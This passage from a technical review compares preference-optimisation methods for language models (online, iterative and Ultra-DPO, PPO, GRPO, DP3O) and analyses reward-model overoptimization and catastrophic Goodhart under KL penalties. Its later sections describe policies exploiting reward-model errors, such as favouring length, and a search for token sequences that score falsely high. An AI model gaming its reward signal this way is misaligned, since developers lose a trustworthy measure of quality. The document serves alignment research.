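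He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, object to AI preferences for a similar reason. They asked AI judges to score responses instead of choosing between pairs, and the scores agreed with human judgements more often than the pairwise choices did. Their method trains the policy to imitate its own responses, weighted by these scores, and it outperformed both OAIF and online RLHF.

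### Iterative DPO

Iterative DPO collects new pairs in large rounds instead of at every step. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives a full recipe for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with three rounds of 20,000 prompts each. In each round, the policy generated several responses to each prompt at two sampling temperatures, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a pair. DPO then trained on these pairs together with those from earlier rounds. The SFT model remained the reference policy throughout. Resetting the reference between rounds would have weakened the constraint that keeps the policy close to the SFT model.

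The best and worst responses differ more than two random samples would, so the model can learn more from each pair. Ranking with a reward model also takes far fewer calls than ranking with a judge that compares responses two at a time, because the reward model scores each response only once. Early runs favoured long answers, and having a single score for each response made it easier to subtract a penalty for length.

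Iterative DPO is only partly on-policy, because the policy changes during a round while its data stays the same. Shorter rounds bring it closer to online DPO. Even so, it scored 31.3% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 22.5% for offline DPO. (The next section examines such comparisons.)

Online and iterative DPO are more complex than standard DPO because they generate text during training and need a judge. If the judge is a reward model, its errors on unfamiliar responses can push the policy toward worse responses, as they can in RLHF.

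### Ultra-DPO

*Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, November 2026) distinguishes RLHF from DPO by where their labels come from. DPO's labels come from people, while RLHF's are the reward model's predictions about the policy's current responses, which the paper calls pseudo-labels. By this definition, online DPO belongs with RLHF, even though it updates on pairs of responses. The experiments support this grouping, since online preference methods and RLHF methods that used the same reward model reached nearly the same reward at the same KL divergence.

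The paper proposes training on both kinds of label at once, as semi-supervised learning does when it combines labelled and unlabelled data. Ultra-DPO needs no separate reward model, because the policy's own implicit reward supplies the pseudo-labels. It maximises

J_DPO(π) + λ · E_{y∼π}[ sg(β₁ · ℓ) − β₂ · ℓ ]

where J_DPO is the negative of the DPO loss with β = β₁, and sg means that training treats the quantity in brackets as a fixed reward. At each step, the system takes one human-labelled pair for the first term and samples several responses from the policy for the second.

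The second term has a surprising gradient:

λ · (β₁ − β₂) · E_{y∼π}[ ℓ · ∇log π(y|x) ]

The expectation is the gradient of the reverse KL, as it was for k1 in the reward. The method worked best with β₁ larger than β₂. In that case the second term is a KL penalty with the sign reversed, so it rewards the policy for moving away from the reference. At the start of training every log-ratio is zero, so this term has no effect. Once training on the human labels has made some responses more likely than they were under the reference, the term makes them more likely still, including responses that appear in no labelled pair.

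This adds no new information about what people prefer, but it can make better use of the labels. When He and colleagues trained on more human data, the implicit reward's accuracy on new pairs stopped improving at about half the dataset, but the policy's responses kept getting better. The implicit reward could therefore identify good responses before the policy could generate them reliably.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and Anthropic's dialogue dataset HH-RLHF. The table gives win rates against the SFT model, as judged by GPT-5.2. The UltraFeedback win rates are length-corrected and use AlpacaEval 2 prompts.

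| | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| **DPO** | 84.3% | 68.7% |
| **Online DPO** | 81.7% | 69.3% |
| **Online IPO** | 83.4% | 74.6% |
| **RLOO** | 84.6% | 70.6% |
| **GRPO** | 81.6% | 73.3% |
| **Ultra-DPO** | 87.8% | 77.9% |

Ultra-DPO using half of the human labels in HH-RLHF also beat the offline methods trained on all of them. Adding the same term to IPO and SimPO improved both.

The new term weakens the restraint on the policy, but lowering β alone in the other methods would not have produced Ultra-DPO's results. He and colleagues tested this by varying the regularisation of each method. DPO's win rate peaked and then fell as the policy drifted, even while its accuracy on held-out pairs kept rising. Ultra-DPO kept improving at KL divergences where the offline methods had already declined.

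RLHF's predicted weakness was harder to find. In the main GRPO run, the reward model's score and the win rate rose together throughout. The online methods' policies fell below 50% agreement with held-out human labels only when the researchers allowed much more drift. Ultra-DPO's agreement also fell with drift but stayed above 55%.

However, Ultra-DPO is sensitive to its settings. With β₂ close to zero, the KL divergence rose sharply and the win rate fell, because the policy was rewarding itself with almost no constraint. The method also relies on the human pairs to guide training correctly, and would amplify any mistakes it had learned from them.

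## Experiments comparing on-policy and offline training

In most experiments, on-policy training produces a better policy than offline DPO from the same preference data. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) cites eight studies with this result. The reason is harder to establish because switching from DPO to RLHF with PPO changes three things at once: the policy trains on fresh responses that it generates, a separate reward model scores them, and the loss is different. Early comparisons changed all three together. Later ones changed one or two at a time and suggest that the loss usually matters least. Researchers still disagree about the other two.

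### DPO's early lead

The 2023 paper that introduced DPO reported that DPO earned more reward than PPO at every KL divergence from the reference model. This result came from the paper's most controlled test, a small one in which GPT-2 Large had to continue the openings of film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied both the preference pairs and the true reward. The researchers made 22 training runs with different methods and settings, and measured reward and KL divergence every 100 steps.

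DPO also beat a version of PPO that received the classifier's scores directly. That version had fresh responses and a perfect reward, so it should have been able to reach the optimal trade-off. The result is therefore stronger evidence that PPO was optimising poorly in those runs than that fresh responses or reward models have little value.

DPO's lead was smaller with larger models. Researchers used each method to train GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, to summarise forum posts, and GPT-4 compared the outputs with summaries written by people. DPO's summaries won 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. On news articles, which were not in the training data, the win rates were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO. Human judges who directly compared the two methods' summaries of forum posts chose DPO's 58% of the time. Dialogue had no useful PPO baseline, because the public PPO model the researchers tried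 never beat its own base model.

### PPO's better results in 2024

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, tuned PPO more carefully and got the opposite result. They trained Llama 2 7B on the dialogue dataset HH-RLHF. GPT-4 preferred PPO's response 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, and called the rest ties. The gap was smaller with iterative DPO, which trains on the policy's own responses: GPT-4 preferred PPO's response 36% of the time and iterative DPO's 28%.

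The tuning consisted of normalising the advantages, using much larger batches, and updating the reference policy as a moving average of the trained policy. These changes made little difference on dialogue, where a reward model not used in training scored PPO at 0.706 before them and 0.718 after, compared with 0.611 for DPO. On programming, they determined whether PPO improved on SFT. After SFT, Code Llama 34B solved 38.6% of the introductory problems in the APPS benchmark within five attempts. PPO with small batches reduced this to 18.0%, and PPO with all three changes raised it to 44.4%.

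The gap was widest on CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems. Each model wrote 1,000 programs per problem and could submit ten of them. PPO solved 22.4% of the problems, SFT 15.2%, iterative DPO 3.2% and DPO none. After one pass over the data, the DPO model was writing meaningless code. The reward came from test cases, so the result is not evidence about reward models trained on human judgements.

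Iterative DPO did worse than SFT despite having almost perfect labels and newly generated programs, which might suggest a weakness in DPO's loss. It also failed to improve on SFT on APPS, but some of its training data there did not come from the model. When the base model produced no correct program for a problem, the researchers used a solution from the dataset as the preferred response. Later experiments on mathematics, described below, found no such weakness in DPO's loss.

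A test on SafeRLHF, which has separate labels for helpfulness and safety, gives clearer evidence about sampling. Starting from a model that had never trained on this dataset, DPO produced safe responses 55.4% of the time and PPO 99.5%. Fine-tuning the starting model on the dataset's safe responses first, so that it wrote more like the data, raised DPO's rate to 71.8%. Iterative DPO from the same fine-tuned model reached 86.7% after one round and 99.9% after four, but its responses were still much less helpful than PPO's.

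The gap between PPO and DPO is modest on general benchmarks. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 with both methods on each of five preference datasets, using identical data for both. PPO had the higher average on all five, by 0.1 to 1.2 points.

| | PPO's average lead over DPO (points) |
|---|---|
| **Coding** | +2.9 |
| **Safety** | +2.3 |
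| **Reasoning** | +1.3 |
| **Instruction following** | +0.1 |
| **Factual knowledge** | −0.1 |
| **Truthfulness** | −2.5 |
| **Overall** | +0.7 |

The choice of data mattered far more than the choice between DPO and PPO. DPO's overall average ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets. PPO may have led in reasoning because its models were much more likely to write out their steps on mathematics problems.

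Ivison and colleagues also varied the reward model and found that a better one did not reliably produce a better policy. A 70-billion-parameter reward model was much better than a 13-billion-parameter one at picking good responses from the SFT model's samples. Choosing the best of several samples raised the benchmark average by 10.3 points with the larger model and 5.8 with the smaller one. After PPO, though, the policy trained with the larger model averaged only 0.6 points higher than the one trained with the smaller model, and the clearest gain was on school mathematics, from 53% to 58%. Training the 13-billion-parameter reward model on a broader mix of data raised its score on a reward-model benchmark from 61.0 to 79.8, but the resulting policy was slightly worse.

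*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* examines when on-policy sampling helps. It separates the effect of sampling from the effect of lowering the probability of bad responses, which both PPO and DPO do. Supervised training on preferred responses only raises probabilities. In experiments ranging from toy problems to the AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback preference datasets, each feature helped, and using both helped more than using either alone.

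Fresh sampling mattered most when the reference policy rarely gave the best responses. If the reference gives the best response once in 10,000 samples, a fixed dataset with two responses per prompt will almost never contain it. An on-policy method can approach it gradually, because each update makes somewhat better responses common enough to sample and compare. If the reference already gives the best responses often, offline supervised training can be enough.

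### The same loss on different data

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used the same loss, IPO, in all their main runs and varied where the response pairs came from.

A model with 11 billion parameters judged responses in place of people. It learned from human comparisons in four datasets, which covered summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and the votes of visitors to the Chatbot Arena website. It then relabelled all the pairs, so its preferences counted as the "true" ones, and the researchers could consult it at any time. The offline policies, with 770 million parameters, trained directly on the relabelled pairs. The on-policy runs had two advantages, fresh responses from the current policy and a separate preference model to judge them. That model was the same size as the offline policies and learned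 from the same relabelled pairs.

The researchers scored each policy by how often the 11-billion-parameter judge preferred its responses to those of a strong baseline. They compared policies at equal KL divergence from the SFT model, so that a method would not score higher simply by moving further from it. On-policy training generally did better at the same divergence, and its best policies beat the best offline ones on all four datasets, with the largest leads in summarisation and helpfulness. It did so with one fixed configuration, while the researchers tried several learning rates, KL weights and training lengths for the offline methods.

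On-policy training may do better because it covers a wider range of responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an on-policy run and trained a new policy on them. Using the pairs in their original order reproduces the first run, because both policies start from the same weights and train on the same batches. When the order was random, the new policy did little better than ordinary offline training, except on Chatbot Arena, where it came close to the on-policy result.

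The shuffling result is the study's strongest evidence for fresh sampling. The shuffled data contained the same responses, with the same labels from the same preference model, so neither coverage nor the separate judge can explain why it worked less well. Shuffling changed how closely the data matched the policy at each point in training. The match did not need to be exact, since a small amount of shuffling did no harm.

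Offline training may also have done worse because its datasets contained poor responses. To test this, the researchers took both responses in each pair from the final on-policy policy, which was very good, and had the 11-billion-parameter judge label them. A policy trained offline on these pairs improved only slightly on the SFT model and remained much worse than the policy that had generated them.

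One likely reason is that the IPO loss controls only the ratio of two responses' probabilities, so a policy can satisfy it and still produce neither response. Pairs with at least one response from the SFT model worked better than pairs from two later policies, even when the later policies differed a lot in quality. For offline training, closeness to the starting policy mattered more than how good the responses were or how much they differed.

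The third test measured how well the policies could tell which of two responses is better, which is what an offline loss trains them to do. The offline policies were more accurate. On the original pairs, their implicit rewards agreed with the judge 60% to 70% of the time, while the on-policy policies stayed below 50%. The on-policy policies still wrote better responses, so poor classification does not explain why the offline policies wrote worse ones. Among the offline runs, accuracy had little correlation with the quality of the writing. An on-policy method gets feedback only on what the policy currently writes, so once the policy stops giving a bad response, training no longer teaches it how that response ranks against others.

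The team then replaced the IPO loss with plain supervised training on the better response in each pair. On-policy training kept its lead on two of the three datasets, but the shuffled data now worked about as well as the fresh data. The timing of the data seems to matter much more for a loss that contrasts two responses than for one that imitates the better one. A plausible reason is that a good response is worth imitating whatever the policy currently writes.

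The gap also persisted in larger policies, with 3 and 11 billion parameters, though it narrowed slowly with size. The gap between fresh and shuffled data narrowed faster on two of three tasks, so the order of the data may matter less for larger models.

### Is judging easier than writing?

Swamy and colleagues ran a similarly controlled comparison but reached a different explanation. They trained Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts, using about 93,000 human comparisons. Both arms used the DPO loss with the same settings. The reward model started from the same SFT checkpoint as the policy and saw the same comparisons.

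In the on-policy arm, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post. The reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a pair for DPO. The researchers call this online DPO, but the policy wrote all its summaries before training began, so it is closer to a single round of iterative DPO.

With GPT-4o as the judge, on-policy training beat offline DPO, and its lead stayed at 10 to 12 percentage points as the researchers trained both on smaller and smaller fractions of the human data. A round of on-policy training also improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO, and it did so by more than a second pass of offline DPO with the same number of steps. To check that the gains did not come only from exploiting GPT-4o's preferences, the researchers also measured how well the policies fitted the human comparisons and how far they had drifted. The extra on-policy round was still an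 improvement on a measure combining the two.

Swamy and colleagues considered five explanations and found each of them insufficient.

The first explanation is that fresh responses are valuable in themselves. An objection from information theory is that the policy's own samples contain no new human judgements. With unlimited computation, one could work out the optimal policy from the reward model without sampling.

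The second explanation is that offline DPO fails to keep the policy close to the reference. This probably contributes, but the gap remained even though both arms used the same loss and the same kind of regularisation. Song and colleagues added a KL penalty to DPO, and that did not fully close the gap either.

A third possible explanation is that on-policy training is an easier optimisation problem. Both arms used the same optimiser for the same number of steps, which rules out the simplest version of this explanation. In a subtler version, the extra pairs add no information but make the solution easier to find, like extra numbers in a Sudoku puzzle. If so, more such pairs should help more. The team also generated pairs for the prompts in the SFT dataset, which nearly tripled the training set, but the win rate barely changed.

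A fourth idea is that reward models make better use of varied data than policies do. The human comparisons involved summaries from many different models, so the researchers replaced them with a narrow dataset in which the SFT policy wrote every summary and GPT-4o chose the winners. An on-policy round still improved the offline DPO policy.

The last explanation is that separate reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses. They do, but in the experiments they were also better on familiar ones. On held-out comparisons from the original dataset, the separate reward model was the most accurate, followed by a reward made from the policy's log-probabilities without a reference, and then by DPO's implicit reward. They ranked in the same order at picking the best of many new samples. Better generalisation to unfamiliar responses therefore doesn't explain why the separate reward model was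 already better on familiar ones.

Swamy and colleagues prefer the explanation that judging a summary is easier to learn than writing one. One piece of evidence is that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of many summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better.

If their explanation is right, the gap should shrink when judging is no longer easier than writing, and they tested this in two ways. They first made writing easier by asking for two-word summaries, and on-policy training then improved the offline DPO policy by only about 1 percentage point. They next made judging harder by replacing human preferences with ROUGE-L, a score for how closely a summary's words and their order match a particular human-written summary. A reward model could predict this score only if it had learned the human summary for each post, which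 would make writing the ideal summary trivial. On-policy training did not improve the policy in this case, while a second pass of offline DPO improved it slightly.

### Where the two explanations conflict

Tang and colleagues argue that the most important factor is that the data matches the current policy. Swamy and colleagues reply that it is unclear how such data could help, since its labels add no information.

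The information argument is sound, but it describes what an ideal learner could extract from the data. The shuffled runs show that real training can do much worse on the same pairs in a different order, so information cannot be the only factor. Constant refreshing is not the whole explanation either, because the summarisation runs showed a gap of 10 points or more without refreshing the data during training.

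The two tests in which the gap disappeared do not settle the dispute. Two-word summaries leave few possible answers, so a fixed dataset covers them better and the policy does not have to move as far. An explanation based on sampling therefore also predicts a small gap there. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model had to learn something close to a separate answer for each post, so it may have been inaccurate. If so, any method that depends on a reward model would gain little.

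One result from the narrow-dataset test favours the sampling explanation. When the SFT policy had written all the offline pairs, an on-policy round from the SFT policy only matched offline DPO. In the main experiment, other models had written the offline pairs, so the on-policy arm changed both the source of the responses and the judge. When both arms used the same source, the separate reward model gave no clear advantage from that starting point. However, GPT-4o both labelled this data and judged the results, so the finding may not carry over to human labels.

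The two studies' findings about classification can both be true because they measured different things. The first found that a policy's accuracy at ranking old responses did not predict the quality of the responses it wrote. The second found that a reward model's accuracy at ranking old responses predicted how well it chose among new ones.

### Refreshing the data more or less often

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied how fresh the training data was, using a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They trained one copy of the model on responses generated by another, which they updated every s training steps. Setting s = 1 gives online DPO, and larger finite values give what they call semi-online DPO. In the offline run, all responses came from the starting model because the generating copy was never updated. They also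 trained the model with GRPO, using fresh responses at every step.

This design separates the effects better than most because all the runs in each task used the same source of reward, and even the offline run learned from the model's own early responses. For mathematics, a program checked the answers. For ordinary user requests, an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the responses, and DPO used the best and worst of them. The table gives accuracy on Math500, a set of mathematics problems, and scores on two benchmarks of general requests, AlpacaEval 2 (corrected for length) and Arena-Hard (judged by GPT-4o).

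| | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting model** | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| **Offline DPO** | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| **Semi-online DPO, s = 100** | 58.9 | – | – |
| **Semi-online DPO, s = 10** | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| **Semi-online DPO, s = 5** | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| **Online DPO, s = 1** | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| **GRPO** | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Generating fresh responses during training mattered more than the choice of loss. Online DPO beat offline DPO by 5 points on mathematics and by 30 on AlpacaEval 2. Online DPO and GRPO were within the margin of error on mathematics, and each won one of the two general benchmarks. The team also tried two variants of DPO, one that pairs every correct answer with every incorrect one and one that adds the GRPO loss, but neither noticeably changed the results.

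The data did not have to be completely fresh. On mathematics, updating every 100 steps worked as well as updating at every step, which agrees with the finding that light shuffling does no harm. On general requests, updating every 100 steps was too unstable to use. That dataset had only 1,000 prompts, so the model went through all of them in 32 steps.

Fresh samples may not account for the whole gap between online and offline training. Some runs also updated the reference policy along with the policy being trained, which weakens the constraint to stay close to the original model. The researchers compared final scores without matching the policies by KL divergence, so the online runs may have gained partly by moving further from the original model. The reward model also favoured long answers, and responses to general requests grew longer during online training. The researchers partly corrected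 for this by using a length-adjusted reward to choose among each model's checkpoints.

Some developers keep training offline because sampling new responses during training takes a lot of compute. *OffSeeker* (2026) describes an agent for long research tasks, where each attempt takes many steps. Its developers had the SFT model make several attempts at each task, asked a stronger language model to score them, and paired the two best with the two worst. They then ran DPO on about 21,000 of these pairs. This method keeps a separate judge and starts from the model's own responses, so it differs from on-policy training only in that it doesn't sample new responses as the model changes.

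### A reward model without fresh responses

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, added a separate reward model to offline training. Their method, DP3O, first trains the reward model on the offline pairs. It then runs DPO on the same pairs, but replaces each recorded label with a mixture of that label and the reward model's predicted probability.

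Suppose the reward model gives the preferred response a 73% chance of winning. If training uses only this prediction, the update stops when the policy's implicit reward also gives 73%, whereas ordinary DPO would keep widening the margin.

The main test used Pythia 2.8B and the HH-RLHF prompts. A 7-billion-parameter reward model, rather than people, labelled and judged the responses. The table gives the average of two win rates, one against the SFT model and one against the dataset's preferred responses.

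| | Clean labels | 30% of labels flipped | 45% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Offline DPO** | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| **DP3O** | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% |
| **Iterative DPO, three rounds** | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% |

With clean labels, using the reward model closed half of the gap between offline and iterative DPO without generating any new responses. Against the dataset's preferred responses, DP3O won 53% of the time and iterative DPO won 61%, so Zhang and colleagues are generous in calling the two methods comparable.

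Softer labels alone do not explain the gain. Two existing methods that soften every label by the same amount did worse than ordinary DPO on clean data. DP3O also did worse when its predictions came from a DPO policy's implicit reward instead of a separate reward model. When both were trained on randomly flipped labels, the implicit reward could memorise them all, while the separate reward model did no better than guessing. The separate model may help because it has far fewer ways to fit noise, since its output layer produces one number rather than a probability for every token. These results support the view that a reward is easier to learn than a policy, and show that the benefit does not depend on reinforcement learning.

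Fresh sampling can make a policy worse when the labels are noisy. With 45% of the labels flipped, the reward model was barely better than chance, and iterative DPO got worse with every round. Its final policy beat the SFT model only 17% of the time. Offline DPO learned little from the same data but did not degrade the policy in this way.

The clean test suited reward models in one respect, because the simulated preferences followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. DP3O's lead over DPO was smaller on UltraFeedback, where it raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 15.1% to 17.6% for Mistral 7B and from 18.2% to 19.3% for Llama 3 8B.

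### The studies side by side

The table lists the main comparisons by what each one changed. "Sampling" means training on fresh responses instead of a fixed dataset, and "judge" means a separate reward or preference model.

| Study | Models | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original DPO paper** | GPT-2 Large, GPT-J | Sampling, judge and loss | DPO ahead of PPO, 61% to 57% on summaries |
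| **Xu and colleagues** | Llama 2 7B, Code Llama | Sampling, judge and loss | PPO ahead, 42% to 30% on dialogue; much further ahead on code |
| **Ivison and colleagues** | Tülu 2 13B | Sampling, judge and loss | PPO ahead by 0.7 points on average |
| **Tang and colleagues** | T5 models, 770M to 11B | Sampling and judge; order of data alone in the shuffled test | On-policy ahead on four datasets; shuffling removed most of the lead |
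| **Swamy and colleagues** | Pythia, 1.4B to 6.9B | Sampling and judge | On-policy ahead by 10 to 12 points; little or no lead in two special tasks |
| **Lanchantin and colleagues** | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Freshness of sampling; loss, separately | Fresh data ahead by 5 points on mathematics; DPO and GRPO similar |
| **Zhang and colleagues** | Pythia 2.8B | Judge alone; then sampling as well | Judge closed half the gap; with 45% of labels flipped, iterative DPO fell far below offline DPO |

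The share of the improvement that came from the judge varied between experiments. Training on the shuffled data gained little from a separate judge's labels, while DP3O closed half the gap with a judge alone. The experiments also differed in their tasks, models, losses and use of the judge. DP3O kept the judge's probabilities, whereas most of the other methods kept only its choice of winner.

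## What the KL penalty prevents and what it does not

A policy can keep earning higher scores from its reward model after its responses have stopped improving, or even as they get worse. This is called overoptimization, and it is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The KL penalty is the standard defence because it keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is reliable. But the penalty depends only on how far the policy has moved from the reference model, regardless of whether its responses have improved.

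### Reward and the square root of KL

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, noticed that the reward model's score rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. The formula for π* gives the same pattern in a simple case. If the reference policy's rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the optimal policy gains s²/β in mean reward and drifts by s²/(2β²) nats. Eliminating β gives

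gain in reward = s · √(2 · KL)

With s = 1, the policy gains 2 points of reward in its first 2 nats of drift and 2 more in the next 6 nats. Other distributions give roughly the same result for small drifts, because a small change in the policy changes the mean reward in proportion to the size of the change and the KL in proportion to the square of that size.

This relation describes the measured reward. Studying what happens to true quality would have required far more judgements than people could supply, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the smaller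 models and scored the results with the gold model.

They optimised in two ways. One was PPO, with no KL penalty in most runs. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold reward followed

d · (a − b · d) for best-of-n

d · (a − b · log d) for PPO

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. Both curves rise, peak and fall. The PPO curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). With a = 1 and b = 0.5, for example, the peak is a gain of 1.36 at 7.4 nats, and the whole gain is gone by 55 nats. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

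Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the policy could drift further before quality fell. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached peak quality at almost the same KL divergence.

Random error in the reward model cannot explain the fall in true reward. Suppose the measured reward is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. True reward then rises by half a point for every point gained in measured reward. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

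### The penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues also trained policies with several KL penalties. The gold reward depended only on how far the policy had drifted, whatever the penalty. A larger penalty made the policy settle at an earlier point on the same curve, much like stopping training early. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the smaller reward model's score but not the gold reward, so the gap between the two was wider than without a penalty.

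A penalty that acts like early stopping is still useful, since most of the damage comes late. But the developer has to know when to stop, and can't tell from the measured reward, because it is still rising when the true reward peaks. Gao and colleagues caution that the penalty's similarity to early stopping may be particularly sensitive to their training settings.

Developers can raise the curve itself by labeling the policy's new responses and retraining the reward model on them. If they do this in k rounds, each covering an equal share of the distance d, the PPO formula predicts an extra gain of b · d · log k. In the example above, four rounds would add about 1.9 to the peak gain of 1.36. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, so it cannot hold for an unlimited number of rounds.

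KL divergence is also a poor way to compare optimization methods. PPO moved much further in KL from the initial policy than best-of-n for the same improvement, and it also moved further before quality fell. A policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases KL without making its outputs better or worse.

### Later tests of the law

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They prove that in a simplified model, the gain in true reward from M comparisons and a drift of at most K nats cannot exceed

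s · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The part with K is the square-root relation again. The other part comes from the fact that M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of N draws from a normal distribution beats the average by about s · √(2 · log N). Once K exceeds the logarithm, further drift cannot bring any more true reward. Doubling the data raises this limit by only about 0.7 nats.

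Tests of the formula used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gold reward grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, and this explained 95% to 99% of the variation. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted far worse. Plain log M was harder to rule out, because for the smallest reward model it fitted almost as well with clean labels and slightly better with noisy ones. The data clearly show that the returns to more comparisons diminish fast, but are less decisive about the exact formula.

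Aouad and colleagues tested selection more than training. They chose or reweighted samples from a fixed model, up to a divergence of about 8 nats, and never updated a policy. Their theory also assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent, so a comparison gives information only about the responses in it. But real reward models generalise to new responses, sometimes wrongly.

The main GRPO run in the Ultra-DPO experiments showed no overoptimization, which is compatible with Gao's curve if the run ended before the peak.

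### Overoptimization without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, but its policies also get worse if they drift too far from the reference model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC (a similar method with a hinge loss), each at seven values of β. They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with summaries written by people.

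Win rates for all three losses rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With small values of β, the 6.9-billion-parameter models often peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data, so repeated exposure to the same pairs cannot fully explain the decline. The smallest model drifted furthest from the reference model, and its win rate fell almost immediately. IPO declined least, with little or no decline at the largest model size. This fits its design, because its loss pulls each pair towards a finite margin.

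Gao's PPO formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in the square root of the KL, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The exact shape of this well-established hump is therefore still uncertain.

The policies seem to exploit simple patterns in the data, such as length. Response length explained much more of the implicit reward in the smaller models than in the larger ones. Adding a length correction to the loss changed the relation between drift and quality but did not prevent quality from declining, so length was not the only cause.

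Within each model size, neither the DPO loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs predicted the win rate. A drop in the probability of preferred responses did not by itself signal a worse win rate either, because win rates first improved as that probability fell and got worse only later.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the loss not fixing the probabilities of responses outside the dataset. This is how the policy in the earlier example could give an unseen response 90% of the probability. In RLHF, a reward model may score such a response wrongly, but the policy has to produce the response during training for the error to affect it. In DPO, an error in the implicit reward is also an error in the policy, because the two are the same function.

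### When reward errors have heavy tails

Gao's curves describe reward models whose errors do moderate damage at moderate distances. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask what happens if a few responses have extremely large errors. They write the measured reward as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is error. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding a threshold t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t.

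If the measured reward has a heavy tail under the reference policy, some policies reach an arbitrarily high mean reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. One such policy raises the total probability of all responses that score above t to c/t. This adds at least about c to the mean reward, since each of those responses scores more than t. As t grows, the policy changes a smaller share of its responses.

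The table shows the KL divergence for c = 10 under a heavy tail, where a response scores above t with probability 1/t³, and under a light tail, where that probability is e^(−t). In every row, the mean measured reward rises by at least 10.

| Threshold t | Share of responses above it | KL with the heavy tail (nats) | KL with the light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100** | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| **1,000** | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
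| **1,000,000** | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

When the reward has a heavy upper tail under the reference policy, a policy can reach a very high average reward with a KL divergence close to zero. If the true quality V has a light tail, such a policy cannot have a noticeably higher average quality than the reference. Kwa and colleagues use the term catastrophic Goodhart for this outcome, where the measured reward rises sharply without a matching gain in true quality. The usual formula for the optimal policy also fails, because it divides by Z(x), the average of exp(r/β) over the reference's responses, and the heavy tail makes this average infinite for every β.

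If the error and the true quality are independent, both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit, true quality instead grows without bound as β approaches zero. The argument therefore depends on how reward errors are distributed in practice.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model with the larger one. The rewards were close to normally distributed, apart from an ambiguous result for the larger model on random tokens. They then searched directly for token sequences with very high rewards. The best one was a very poor exploit, because a policy that used it 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in mean reward at a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the reference model.

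Catastrophic Goodhart therefore looks unlikely for reward models like these, although two models are a small sample and the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible inputs. A bounded reward cannot have a heavy tail, so limiting the scores prevents the problem. But a limit can be a drawback when extreme outcomes matter. For example, a trading agent has no reason to prefer a bad loss to a ruinous one if both receive the minimum reward.

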